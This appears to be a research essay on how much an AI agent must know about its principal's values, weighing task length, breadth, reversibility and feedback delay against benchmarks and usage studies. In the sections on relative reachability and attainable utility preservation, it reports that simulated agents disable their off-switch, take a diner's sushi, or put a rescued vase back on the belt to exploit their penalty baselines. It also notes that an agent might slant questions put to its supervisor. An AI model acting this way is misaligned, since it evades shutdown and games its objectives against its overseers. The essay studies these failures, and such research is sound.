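
2d(d + 1) × ln(4√d ÷ ε)

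This limit depends on the number of concerns, not on the number of tasks, and it holds even if somebody chooses the tasks to make the agent err. With ε = 0.1 on the paper's scale, the limit is 48 mistakes for two concerns, 175 for four and about 1,540 for twelve. Amin and colleagues also prove that, when the agent can't choose its tasks, the worst-case number of mistakes for any method grows at least in proportion to d.

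The limit of 48 mistakes is too high to be useful for eighteen paper orders, since the agent could get every order wrong and still stay below it. Early in a relationship, more tasks can still mean more to learn, but breadth limits the total no matter how long the relationship lasts. If tasks are all alike, the agent learns little from them but already knows what to do. It is likely to make a mistake on an unfamiliar task, but it may then learn something about what the person values.

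Length has a further effect if the person cares about her total loss, because nobody corrects losses smaller than ε, and they add up. To keep the sum of these losses across T tasks below 1, the agent must work with ε = 1/T.

| Concerns | Tasks | Limit on mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20 | 203 |
| 4 | 2,000 | 387 |
| 12 | 20 | 1,755 |

Multiplying the number of tasks by 100 less than doubles the limit, while tripling the number of concerns multiplies it by almost nine. These figures assume that each demonstration fully reveals the person's average behavior. If she shows the agent only one example, in a task where chance affects the outcome, the limit grows roughly with 1/ε². The length of the relationship would then matter much more to someone who cares about the total.

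All these results assume that the person notices every significant mistake, corrects it at once, and can carry on afterwards.

### Tasks that take twelve minutes

Ratings of ordinary work seem at first to show that horizon matters. In *The Delegation Divide*, Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño (2026) had two language models rate 18,796 tasks from O\*NET, an American database of occupations. The models judged that an agent could complete only 2.4% of the tasks if a person did nothing but assign the task and accept the result. Tasks that take a person about 12 minutes were the most likely to be in this group, and the likelihood fell as tasks got longer.

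Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño say that long tasks are harder to delegate fully because they bundle several steps, including judgement, coordination or sign-off, and not because of length itself. A single step that needs a person rules out full delegation. Suppose each quarter of an hour has an independent 10% chance of including such a step. A one-hour task would then have a 66% chance of including none, and an eight-hour task only 3%. The longer task would nearly always need a person, even though no part of it required more knowledge of anyone's values than any part of the shorter one.

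The pattern may not be real, because the models supplied both the rating and the duration in the same answer. A task's apparent complexity alone might have led a model to give it a long duration and a low rating. Both models also came from one company, Anthropic.

The models' judgements of full delegation are particularly uncertain. A group led by one of the two researchers rated 300 of the tasks without seeing the models' answers. It judged 50 of them fully delegable, but the models' consensus rated 42 of those only partially delegable. The ratings also depended on the wording of the request. One model's average rating for 1,500 tasks rose from 1.04 to 1.53, on a scale from 0 to 3, when the researchers left in a standard instruction describing the model as a coding agent.

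The ratings also measure what an agent can do, not what it must know about someone's preferences. A task can get a low rating because it requires physical presence or a licensed person's signature. The index is therefore weak evidence that longer tasks require more knowledge of the principal's values.

### Long tasks with missing instructions

Benchmarks could separate the effect of task length from that of missing knowledge, but recent ones mostly vary what is missing. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) removed one or two pieces of information from long office, coding and tool-use tasks. On the tool-use tasks, all five models tested did worse with two pieces missing than with one. Claude Opus 4.5's success rate, for example, fell from 60.5% to 38.7%. *AM-Bench* (2026) has 48 tasks, each with a complete version and six others in which the goal, context or constraints are ambiguous or missing.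 Missing information did more harm than ambiguous information in all three cases.

Other benchmarks come closer to what happens as a task goes on. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), each task has three to five gaps that the agent discovers only as it works. An agent that looks longer finds more gaps, but the designers fixed their number in advance. *iPrefBench* (2026) separates details that an agent can infer from a user's history from those it can learn only by asking, such as what is special about the present occasion. A longer history helps only with the first kind. *VitaBench 2.0* (2026) uses histories that cover more than ten years, but the users' preferences drift during that time, so its results can't show the effect of length when preferences are stable.

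None of these benchmarks appears to vary task length while holding the missing information fixed. The nearest is *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, which gives an agent the information it lacks at different points in the task, measured relative to the number of actions a fully informed agent takes. For cases where the missing information concerned the goal, the table gives the share in which at least one of three attempts succeeded.

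| Tasks | Actions | Informed at start | At 10% | At 50% | At 90% | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use (MCP-Atlas) | 6–20 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Code repair (SWE-Bench Pro) | 1–121 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.46 |

Information that arrived halfway through was almost useless in the short tool-use tasks, while information that arrived near the end still helped a good deal in the coding tasks, some of which are much longer. This is the opposite of what we would expect if length made late information useless. The coding result also contradicts the paper's general claim that an answer after the midpoint is worse than none.

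Reversibility may explain the difference, since an agent can rewrite code. In the paper's model, the agent can't undo its actions, so the value of a late answer is limited by the share of them that already depend on the missing fact. But the two sets of tasks also differ in other ways, and the results for each come from only about twenty combinations of task and model. A third set, of office tasks, was too difficult for the agents to show a clear effect.

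### When feedback comes too late

The length of the horizon matters more when the principal is slow to discover mistakes. Suppose the household prints records it means to keep for decades, and the cheapest paper turns yellow after a year. The shop accepts returns for 30 days, so each order is as easy to undo as before. But by the time the first pages turn yellow, the agent has placed six orders, and the household can return only the latest one, if any.

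Say there is a 10% chance that the household minds yellow paper, each wrong box is as bad as losing £3, and a question is as bad as losing 60p. For a single order, the expected loss from not asking is 30p, so the agent shouldn't ask. Over six orders it is £1.80, so the agent should ask. Over eighteen orders it is still about £1.80, because a household that minds would complain after a year and the agent would then change the paper.

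A longer task therefore adds to the loss only until feedback arrives. The loss depends on how many decisions the agent makes before the results of the first one show. If they show only after the last decision, every decision counts. Someone who discovers at 65 that her pension fund never suited her can't correct any of the 360 monthly payments an agent made into it, so the agent needed to know from the start what she wanted. Late discovery also makes a missing concern more dangerous, since an omission that does no harm at first can become harmful as the agent goes on.

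Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. The typical fault entered 18% of the way through a run, and the typical gap before its symptom appeared was 67% of the run. If that proportion holds for runs of any length, the symptom would appear about 13 steps after the fault in a 20-step run and about 134 steps after it in a 200-step run. Returning the agents to an earlier state would have been enough to fix the failure in only 35 cases. In most of the others, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the agents would have followed again.

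These figures probably overstate the delay. Wang and colleagues placed the symptom at the step where the wrong final answer appeared or the run ended, so a fault that entered early necessarily had a long gap. A language model also did the annotation, and the faults were mostly bad decisions and invented facts, not misunderstandings of someone's values. Quicker feedback would not always have helped either. In 72% of the runs, evidence against the error appeared before the failure, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it.

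### An experiment that could settle it

A factorial experiment, which tests every combination of several factors, could separate length from the things that usually come with it. Four factors with two levels each would give sixteen versions of a task:

| Factor | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Number of decisions | 6 | 60 |
| Concerns affected | 2 | 12 |
| Undoing a decision | Free until the next decision | Impossible |
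| Feedback | Before the next decision | After the last decision |

The experimenters would use simulated principals with known, unchanging preferences and keep the stakes of each decision the same. Every concern that comes up in the longer version would also have to come up in the six-decision version, or the longer version would be broader in practice.

Before each run, experimenters would tell the agent some of its principal's preferences. They would then record the smallest number of preferences that kept the agent's loss within a set tolerance, measuring that loss against a copy of the agent that knew all the preferences. A sixty-decision task is harder than a six-decision one even for a fully informed agent, and without this comparison the extra difficulty would look like a need to know more about the principal's values. *AM-Bench* already includes complete versions of its tasks that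 serve this purpose.

Telling the agent the preferences also keeps its skill at asking questions from affecting the result. In *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (2026), no model tested could consistently work out what users with vague requests wanted, even after 15 turns. *Beyond Oracle Communication* (2026) found that agents that recovered more of a user's intent didn't always complete more tasks, which is another reason to measure knowledge and success separately. It also found that changing the simulated user could affect difficulty as much as a major change to the agent, so the experiment would need several kinds of principal.

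The experimenters should set the tolerance in two ways, per decision and for the whole task, because small repeated losses matter only under the whole-task tolerance. The clearest test of length would compare six decisions with sixty under the per-decision tolerance, with the same concerns and quick feedback in both versions. If the agent needed to know more preferences for the longer version, length would matter in itself. If it needed more only when feedback came at the end, the delay would be the cause. The theorem about repeated tasks suggests that length should make little difference when feedback is quick, but it doesn't cover a principal who finds out about every mistake at the end.

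## Can an agent judge reversibility without knowing its principal's values?

Suppose a woman asks an agent to free up space on her old laptop, and it permanently deletes a second copy of a holiday photo and the only recording of her dead father's voice. The agent uses the same command for both files and neither can be recovered, but she may never get over losing the recording, while she will never notice that the extra photo is gone.

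If an agent can tell from facts alone which acts are irreversible, it could pause before those, act freely the rest of the time, and need to know very little about its principal. Otherwise, it needs to know her values to decide when to pause.

Facts help with this pair, because an agent can compare the files and find that the photo has an identical copy. But suppose the laptop also holds forty minutes of muffled noise that her phone recorded by accident in her pocket. That recording is unique too, and the files' size, format and number of copies don't show which one she would miss. An agent that asks before deleting anything unique will ask about both. If she has 10,000 unique files and would miss twelve, it will ask about 9,988 that she wouldn't miss. So an agent can recognise a final deletion without knowing her values, but it needs to know something about them to ask fewer questions.

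### Restoring, compensating, or neither

After a mistake, someone may be able to restore the earlier state, compensate for the loss, or do neither. Retrieving a file from a backup restores it. A refund for a cancelled flight compensates the traveller, though someone else may have her seat. Nobody can make the recipient of a private letter forget what it said.

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, turn this into five classes for the software tools that AI agents use. The lowest class covers calls that only read information. The next requires exact restoration, which has three conditions:

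1. Somebody has a full record of the earlier state.
2. The principal can write that state back without anyone else's help.
3. No outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

All three are questions of fact. The middle class, compensation, allows a limited difference to remain if the principal accepts it, which depends on her values. The two highest classes include destructive changes and disclosure to outsiders. *Revisable by Design* (2026) draws a similar line, counting an action as irreversible if no compensation exists or if the cost of compensation is prohibitive. A £150 rebooking fee may be prohibitive for a student but trivial for her employer.

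Even exact restoration requires a choice about what has to match. When Waghmare and Sufi tested recovery in Git, a program that tracks changes to files, they compared the files and pending changes but left out some timestamps. Programmers rarely care about those timestamps, but a family photo restored with today's date would be out of order in an album sorted by date.

People may also no longer want the earlier state. In another of their tests, an agent edited a file, a second person then added to it, and restoring the agent's saved copy erased the second person's work. A more careful method compared the saved copy with the later versions. It undid only the agent's edit when the two changes were in separate paragraphs, but left the conflict for someone else to resolve when they overlapped.

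### Relative reachability

Before language-model agents were common, researchers tried to measure an agent's side effects without referring to anyone's values. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the agent's reward:

total reward = task reward − β × (distance between the current state and a baseline state)

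β determines how much the penalty counts. An agent crossing a room should walk round a vase, but an agent making an omelette has to break eggs, and both breakages are irreversible. With a suitable β, the penalty is larger than the small gain from walking through the vase and smaller than the reward for the omelette.

To measure the distance, they start from reachability. In its simplest form, this is the highest probability with which the agent could ever get from one state to another. Relative reachability is then the average loss of it:

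distance = average, over all states s, of max(reachability of s from the baseline − reachability of s from the current state, 0)

Suppose a folder holds ten recordings, including one of a father's voice and one of noise from a pocket, and deleted recordings can't be recovered. The folder has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible contents, all reachable at first. Deleting any one recording puts 512 of them out of reach, so the distance is 0.5 whether the agent deletes the father's voice or the pocket noise. If the new state then becomes the baseline, the second deletion counts for 0.25 and the third for 0.125, so the father's voice would carry the smallest penalty if the agent deleted it last. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that people value access to some states much more than others, and they suggest giving each state a weight, which the agent could learn from human feedback.

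The choice of baseline creates problems of its own. They compared three baselines in small simulated worlds made of squares on a grid:

- **The starting state.** In one world, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry diner. Once he eats it, the starting state is out of reach, so the agent takes the dish away from him.
- **Inaction from the beginning.** In another, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it falls. Had the agent done nothing, the vase would have broken, so an intact vase counts as a side effect. The agent collects its reward and puts the vase back on the belt.
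- **Inaction at the latest step.** This compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, and it avoids both problems.

A third world tested whether the penalty reflects how much an action closes off. Pushing a box into a corner leaves it stuck for good, while pushing it sideways leaves it movable, although the agent can't return to exactly the same position. A cruder penalty, based only on whether the agent could return to the baseline, was the same for both moves, but relative reachability penalised the corner move more. Combined with the third baseline, relative reachability produced the desired behaviour in all three worlds.

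The designers' values did enter these experiments, through β. Krakovna and colleagues tried eight settings of β for each penalty in each world and kept the one that scored best on the designer's true preferences, which the agent couldn't observe. Choosing among eight settings conveys at most three bits about those preferences, which is very little. But the worlds were also tiny, and the exact calculation requires comparing every pair of states.

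### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced states with goals. Their agent has its main task and a set of auxiliary goals that it doesn't pursue. The penalty for an action is how much it changes the agent's ability to achieve them:

penalty = sum, over the auxiliary goals, of |value attainable after the action − value attainable after doing nothing|

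"Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation" penalizes an agent for actions that change how well it could achieve a set of auxiliary goals, compared with doing nothing. The penalty is the total change in attainable value across these goals, divided by the total value attainable after doing nothing and multiplied by a constant λ. It is subtracted from the task reward. Breaking a vase, for example, interferes with every goal that involves vases. If the designer's real goal involves them too, an agent that preserves its ability to achieve many other goals will often preserve its ability to achieve that one, without knowing what it is. The auxiliary goals in the tests were random, and five were enough to make the agent avoid side effects.

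The penalty counts gains in ability as well as losses, because an agent that disables its off-switch becomes better able to achieve almost any goal. Turner and colleagues compared their method with relative reachability and with an agent that had no penalty:

| What the agent should avoid | Attainable utility preservation | Relative reachability | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a crate into a corner | Avoided | Avoided | Not avoided |
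| Bumping into a person | Avoided | Avoided | Not avoided |
| Disabling its off-switch | Avoided | Not avoided | Not avoided |
| Rescuing a vase, then putting it back on the belt | Avoided | Not avoided | Avoided |
| Stopping a pallet on its way to a person | Avoided | Avoided | Avoided |

The version of relative reachability tested here used inaction from the beginning as its baseline and counted only losses. Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five tests if it used their design choices instead.

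Their method had trouble with delayed effects. A simpler version, which compared actions only one step ahead, disabled the off-switch. The agent could still disable the switch one step later, so disabling it now seemed to change very little. With their settings, the penalty was 1, but it would have been 250 if disabling the switch had been compared with actually being shut down.

The expected penalty is also the same for the father's voice and the noise, because a goal drawn at random is no more likely to depend on one file than the other. Turner and colleagues speculate that in more complicated settings, a few auxiliary goals related to the task would make an agent suitably cautious. An agent that had learned to handle vases and clean floors would be careful about both. To protect the recording this way, someone would have to cover the woman's interest in it by including a goal such as playing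 old family recordings. The agent wouldn't need to know how much she values her father's voice compared with disk space, so in the terms used earlier, this takes scope but hardly any precision.

### Agents that classify or undo their own actions

Recent systems for language-model agents mostly rely on people to write down in advance which actions can be undone. Waghmare and Sufi rated 536 tools, of which 203 do more than read information. They rated only 31 of those 203 as exactly restorable, so an agent that paused before using any of the others would pause for 172 tools.

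They then applied their classes to recorded runs of an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Over 1,209 harmless runs, the system would have asked for approval 1,904 times. A rule requiring approval before every change, reversible or not, would have led to 1,895 requests, so judging reversibility did not reduce the number of questions put to the principal. The system caught the harmful action in all 29 attacks they could analyse, compared with 18 for the simpler rule, but all the extra catches came from treating web browsing as a possible leak.

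The factual part of the judgement isn't straightforward either. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the ratings with an AI system's help, only 75 matched the originals, and 67 were higher. Some differences turned on whether outsiders might have seen a change, or on who was able to reverse it. (He mostly approved ratings that the AI had proposed, so this isn't a test of whether independent people would agree.)

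Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, score reversibility on a scale from 0 to 1 by searching for a sequence of actions that would undo what the agent proposes. A human curator writes the rules for each domain. If an action can only be compensated, the score is

confidence in the rule × (1 − loss weight)

where the loss weight represents something like a cancellation fee. The sequence gets the score of its weakest step, and the system blocks anything below 0.8. With full confidence in the rule, a loss weight of 0.1 gives 0.9 and the agent may proceed, while a loss weight of 0.3 gives 0.7 and it may not. The curator has thus decided how bad a fee is before any customer appears. That is a value judgement, and it comes from somebody other than the principal.

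In simulated customer service, this gate raised the average task score for four of six models on airline tasks, by 0.11 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. It lowered the score for five of the six on retail tasks, where the outcome depends more on what the customer wants. Kang and colleagues suggest that reversibility may fit some domains better than others, but they haven't established the cause. The scores measure task completion, so they don't show how much harm the gate prevented.

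Saving a copy first requires less judgement. *Parallax* (2026) describes a system that takes a snapshot before every destructive change to a file, database or configuration. An agent that keeps every recording doesn't have to know which one contains the father's voice. This is the best case for judging reversibility without knowing the principal's values. Snapshots cover much ordinary computer work, but not sent emails or other companies' systems, for which *Parallax* recommends human approval. Keeping a copy would also defeat the purpose of deleting the ex-husband's letters if the woman wanted them gone for good.

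Snapshots help only if somebody finds out that something needs restoring. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) tested agents on requests that could fit more than one item. In one condition, four of 13 agents went ahead 21 to 44 percentage points more often when the action was reversible. That may be reasonable, but of the 12 agents that went ahead in another condition, 11 told the user in at most half of the runs in which they acted. People may also overestimate what an undo button can do, so the rollback screen in *Task-State Governance* (2026) marks the steps that the system can't compensate for.

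### Armstrong and Shah on neutral measures

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, argues that a powerful agent can't be safe without learning human values, because those values determine which of its effects count as "large" or "dangerous". He imagines an AI that slightly unbalances the Earth, shifting the planets' orbits within a billion years. Measured by the mass displaced, killing every human would be a far smaller effect. People don't mind the change in orbits, or which way chaotic effects push the weather, but they care a great deal about physically smaller things, such as their survival and savings. Any powerful agent will affect the world somehow, so it has to weigh such effects against one another.

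The alignment researcher Rohin Shah has argued that no measure of impact can be independent of human values, safe and useful all at once. For example, if the best possible result of a task is worth 1 and any action incurs a penalty of 2, the agent will do nothing. This penalty doesn't depend on human values and keeps the agent from causing a catastrophe, but the agent is useless. Victoria Krakovna, who led the work on relative reachability, said on the AXRP podcast in 2021 that she largely agreed with him.

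Shah disagrees with Armstrong about how much follows from this. He says that any very capable AI will know something about human values, and that even GPT-3, a language model from 2020, knew a lot about them. But he denies that designers must therefore build in all human values. He says an agent could instead do what a well-motivated person would do in the same job.

Armstrong described a hard case in which an AI realises that its actions will decide which of two new AI designs people deploy, and either design would put the world in an unfamiliar situation. Shah replied that a good assistant would tell its principal about the two possibilities, help her understand the consequences and ask which she prefers. If her answer would depend on the order of the questions, the assistant could ask how she wants to be asked. If there were no time to ask, it would have to guess, but he expects that to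 be rare.

Another participant in the discussion argued that an AI could learn what people widely regard as uncontroversial by watching many videos. More complicated norms would require more videos, but getting the AI to follow them would be no harder. Learning one person's idiosyncrasies would take much more work. Somebody else suggested that recognising a morally neutral effect may be easier than recognising an improvement. Armstrong answered that acts usually have both good and bad effects, so an agent must understand both to judge whether the balance is acceptable.

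His answer is convincing for an agent that must decide alone, but less so for one that only has to decide whether to ask. As with the two brooches, deciding whether to ask takes much coarser knowledge. For the father's voice, it would be enough to know that people often treasure recordings of their parents. Such general knowledge will still miss some cases. For example, only she would know if the muffled recording came from the last walk she took with her father.

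How much an agent must know also depends on how much it can foresee. One participant pointed out that people aren't indifferent to the weather and leave it to luck only because they can't control it. If an agent knew that running a fan would eventually steer a hurricane towards a city, it would face a harder decision than a person who ran the same fan without knowing this.

### When doing nothing is final

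A further proposal from the same discussion is to make inaction the default. The agent would act only if its plan bore less than a 1% resemblance to "causing destruction", to "something my supervisor wouldn't like", and so on. If no plan passed, it would do nothing, which would always be allowed. To keep it from being permanently stuck, it could ask its supervisor to approve a plan. And because it might slant the question to get the answer it wanted, it would send raw data for her to inspect instead of choosing its own words. (A critic replied that an agent searching for plans that satisfy written criteria will find bad ones that happen to pass, much as the agent that compares 10,000 cottages finds the one beside the quarry.)

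This default requires no trade-off weights, but inaction can be irreversible too. Suppose the father's voice survives only in a voicemail, which the phone company will delete when the contract ends on Friday unless the agent renews it for £40. The agent can't reach the daughter and can't tell whether she would approve.

Neither penalty can separate this case from the diner and his sushi:

| What happens if the agent does nothing | Starting-state baseline | Either inaction baseline | What people want |
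|---|---|---|---|
| The diner eats the sushi | Counts as a loss | No penalty | Leave it alone |
| The phone company deletes the voicemail | Counts as a loss | No penalty | Save it |

The voicemail and the man's dinner will both disappear for good unless the agent steps in. A starting-state baseline gives the agent an incentive to rescue the voicemail and take away the man's dinner, while an inaction baseline makes it leave both alone. To rescue only the voicemail, the agent has to know that people want to keep the voicemail and eat the dinner.

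Krakovna and colleagues describe a similar problem with an agent driving a car on a winding road. If the agent did nothing at any moment, the car would crash, so an agent whose effects are compared with that outcome receives no penalty for spilling coffee in the car. They suggest a better default, such as following the road, but say it is hard to define one that works for every task.

The proposal for the inaction default came with the caveat that people would have to keep such an agent away from jobs where inaction is dangerous, such as driving or running an electricity grid. That excludes the dramatic cases, but much ordinary delegated work also has deadlines, since offers expire and subscriptions lapse. An agent can find the dates without knowing anybody's values and ask before each one. But as with the 10,000 files, it must either ask about everything or know which losses its principal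 would mind.

### Measuring what a good pause requires

Existing studies don't show how much an agent must know about its principal's values to judge reversibility. Kang and colleagues measured task scores, and Waghmare and Sufi counted requests for approval, but neither team asked principals which pauses they would have wanted.

An experiment could collect actions and missed deadlines from agents' real work and ask each principal which ones the agent should have checked with her first. Researchers would then give copies of an agent increasing amounts of information and have each copy decide where to pause:

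1. Facts about the action, such as backups, permissions and who has seen the result.
2. The same facts, plus general knowledge of what people care about.
3. All of that, plus a list of this principal's concerns.
4. All of that, plus how she trades one concern against another.

They would set every copy to miss no more than 1% of the pauses she wanted, then compare how many unnecessary pauses each made. If the first copy did as well as the fourth, an agent could judge reversibility from facts alone. If the second or third did, Shah would be right that the agent needs some knowledge of values but not all of it. If the fourth did much better than the other three, that would support Armstrong. The set should include pairs like the two recordings, where the operation is the same and only its meaning to the principal differs, and cases like the voicemail, where the loss comes from waiting.

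Several people should also rate each action, answering separately whether anyone could restore the earlier state and whether the principal would mind any remaining difference. If they disagreed about the first question, the agent would need better facts or clearer definitions. If they agreed about the first but disagreed about the second, it would need to know more about the principal. Waghmare and Sufi originally proposed a study of agreement among three raters but haven't carried it out. The full experiment would have to be fairly large, because an agent must pause every time the principal would want it to in about 300 such cases before researchers can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of them.

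## How the four features occur together in real delegated work

Selling a house usually takes longer than ordering printer paper, affects more of the owner's life, puts more money at risk and is harder to undo. If most delegated work followed this pattern, it would matter little in practice which feature requires an agent to know more. A developer could have agents ask more questions on long tasks, which would also be the broad, high-stakes and irreversible ones. But if the features often occur separately, that agent would ask a household needless questions about repeat orders of printer paper and ask none before permanently deleting files in a single step.

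Nobody appears to have measured all four features on the same delegated tasks. The closest studies cover two or three of them, and one combines the features it covers into a single score.

### One scale for 249,834 conversations

For *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale*, researchers at Stanford used an Anthropic tool to classify conversations people had with Claude on its consumer website in April and May 2026. A language model assigned the task in each conversation to one of four tiers, based on how hard the outcome would be to undo, who would see it, and how much harm an error would do.

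| Tier | Share of conversations with a task | Share of all conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Ephemeral | 20% | 13% |
| Operational | 24% | 16% |
| Consequential | 44% | 29% |
| High stakes | 12% | 8% |
| No actionable task | – | 34% |

The researchers print the full total of 249,834 conversations beside the tier shares, but those shares add up to 100% without the 34% of conversations that had no actionable task. They must therefore be shares of the other two-thirds, or about 165,000 conversations. A separate yes-or-no question about whether each task was high-stakes supports this. The model classified 19,447 conversations as high-stakes, which is 7.8% of the full total and about 12% of two-thirds of it. So the 56% of conversations reported to reach the consequential tier or higher are about 37% of all 249,834 conversations with Claude.

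The model wrote a sentence on each of the three dimensions but recorded only the tier, so the results don't show how often irreversible tasks were also serious. Suppose 120 of 1,000 tasks are in the top tier. All 120 could be both serious and irreversible, or 60 could be irreversible but trivial and the other 60 serious but easy to reverse. The index is 12% either way. But as in the clock and mug examples, what an agent must know in advance depends on the smaller of the loss and the burden of reversing it. The agent would need to know a good deal before all 120 tasks in the first case, but before hardly any of them in the second. Separate scores for each dimension, like the entries in Tomašev and colleagues' list of task characteristics, would distinguish the two cases.

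Visibility also complicates the index because it isn't one of the four features. For example, the researchers classed a student's request for a 1,000-word speech on the Rohingya crisis in Myanmar as consequential because the speech would have an audience, concerned a sensitive subject and could affect a grade. But the student could rewrite it any number of times before giving it.

The labels are uncertain. The researchers revised the model's instructions until its labels matched their own on all ten sample conversations, up from 56% agreement at the first attempt. Ten matches out of ten are compatible with a true error rate of up to about 26%, and the rate could be higher because the researchers tuned the instructions on those same ten conversations.

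Conversations grew longer as the tier rose, from an average of 6.5 turns for ephemeral ones to 12.4 for high-stakes ones, which is some evidence that horizon is correlated with the other features. However, someone who spends twelve turns questioning a draft contract is supervising closely, which is nearly the opposite of leaving an agent to work alone for longer. Users accepted the output unchanged in 21% of ephemeral conversations but only 13% of high-stakes ones. They also worded their requests more precisely as the tier rose, scoring 21% higher on the study's scale in the top tier than in the bottom one. People may therefore say more about what they want when the stakes are higher, although some of the extra precision was probably technical detail.

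The person led and the AI assisted in 72% of these conversations, so most of them weren't delegation. The sample also excludes Claude Code and Claude Cowork, the products in which Claude acts as an agent.

Even a complete record of delegated work could mislead, because people choose what to delegate. Suppose half of a woman's 100 tasks are high-stakes, half are irreversible, and the two features are unrelated, so 25 tasks have both. If she keeps those 25 for herself, none of the high-stakes tasks she delegates is irreversible, while half of the low-stakes ones are. In her agent's records, high-stakes tasks would appear never to be irreversible, though the two features are unrelated across all her tasks. The conversations show signs of such selection. The AI did most or all of the work in 59% of those about making slide decks, but only 5% of those about personal medical guidance.

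### Rare irreversible actions in long tasks

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used Claude to classify a random sample of 998,481 tool calls, which are single actions such as running code or sending a message. Only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible.

This makes agents' work sound easy to undo, but a long task contains many actions. If each action had an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, the chance that a task included at least one would grow quickly:

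| Actions in the task | Chance of at least one irreversible action |
|---|---|
| 10 | 8% |
| 100 | 55% |
| 500 | 98% |

If irreversible actions were spread evenly across steps, horizon and irreversibility would go together because longer tasks have more steps. In practice, irreversible actions must cluster in certain kinds of task. An agent that answers customers' emails sends one every few steps, while an agent that edits code may work all day without doing anything final. Software engineering accounts for nearly half of the sampled calls, and tasks with many repeated file edits contribute more calls than short tasks do. The share of *tasks* with an irreversible step could therefore be far above 0.8%. Anthropic can't calculate that share because it can't reliably link calls from its customers' agents into whole tasks.

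The figure also depends on what counts as irreversible. Waghmare and Sufi count any change that cannot be exactly undone, and by this stricter standard nearly a third of tools make irreversible changes, although agents may seldom use many of them.

Claude also rated each call from 1 to 10 for autonomy and for risk, meaning the harm that could follow if something went wrong. Routine checks that a computer system was working averaged 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk. Like the paper orders, such checks could continue for years with little risk of harm. Retrieving patients' medical records averaged 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk. Greater autonomy therefore does not always mean higher stakes, although Anthropic suspects that many of the riskiest calls came from tests rather than real use.

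People also seem to watch complex work less closely. A person was involved in some way in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and 67% of calls on highly complex ones. These figures are upper limits, because Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and that complex tasks may come from experienced users who trust the agent more. An agent on a complex task gets fewer corrections, so it may need to know more before it starts.

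The reasons Claude Code stops during a task give a rough idea of what it lacks. It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Across a sample of 500,000 completed turns, the common reasons for stopping were:

- to offer a choice between approaches (35%)
- to get diagnostic information or test results (21%)
- to clarify a vague or incomplete request (13%)
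- to ask for passwords or access (12%)
- to get approval for an action (11%)

Choices, clarifications and approvals made up 59% of the stops, and these could have depended on what the user wanted. Another third were for facts or access that knowing the user's values wouldn't provide. This is the closest thing to evidence from real work that more complex tasks require more knowledge of values. But complexity combines length, breadth and difficulty, and Anthropic warns that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments.

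Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of the time Claude Code worked before stopping rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, while the median stayed at around 45 seconds. In a separate analysis of about 400,000 sessions, Anthropic compared tasks with freelance job postings and estimated that the typical task's value rose by about 25% over the seven months to April 2026. These trends don't show that longer tasks are more valuable, because the increase in working time was among the longest turns, not typical tasks. A job's price also doesn't measure its stakes, since a cheap job done badly can do a lot of damage.

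### Twenty students and an email

An experimenter can choose tasks that separate the features. In *Assistant or Actor?*, 20 computer science undergraduates each used OpenClaw, an open-source agent, for five tasks. After each task they rated, from 1 to 5, how much they trusted the agent and how much they wanted it to ask before acting.

| Task | Privacy exposure | Stakes | Reversible | Trust | Wanted to be asked |
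|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a tuition deadline | Low | Low | Yes | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | Moderate | Moderate | No | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare internship offers | Low | Moderate | Yes | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan two days | Low | Low | Yes | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check that an assignment is ready to submit | Moderate | High | No | 3.80 | 2.40 |

The students wanted to be asked about the email much more than about any other task, including the one with the highest stakes. The researchers conclude that high stakes alone aren't enough to produce this reaction. Their reversibility label doesn't explain it either, because they also classed the assignment check as irreversible, and the students wanted to be asked about it least. The label describes what would happen if a student submitted the wrong file, but the agent only identified a file, which the student could check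 before submitting. Whether an agent should pause depends on whether its own next action is final.

The five tasks don't fully separate the features, either. The two irreversible tasks also had more privacy exposure than the others, and no task combined high stakes with easy reversal. The email was the only task in which the agent contacted someone else, and students also rated it the least successful. The researchers say they can't isolate the cause, and they call for an experiment that varies reversibility and visibility independently while holding stakes constant.

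The ratings measure how much students wanted to be asked, which differs from how much the agent needed to know. Students were content for the agent to compare internships without asking first, even though a good comparison depended on their priorities. All 20 mentioned that the agent had sent the email without asking, although most thought the email itself was adequate or good. Their complaint was about permission, so they could have made it even if the agent had known exactly what they wanted to say.

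One student's reason did concern values. This student had told the agent to send the email once it was written, but still wanted to review it first, in case there was something to add or leave out. Some preferences come to mind only when the person sees a draft, so an agent can't learn them by asking questions before it writes one.

### What people say they would delegate

Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI. They wrote 45 scenarios, five for each of nine areas of life, and each person rated one scenario from every area. The main question was how much of the task the person would want an AI system to do if it could do all of it. Answers ranged from 0 (none) to 4 (the entire amount). Travel scored highest at 2.40, then communication at 2.37, and mental health and emotional support scored lowest at 1.51.

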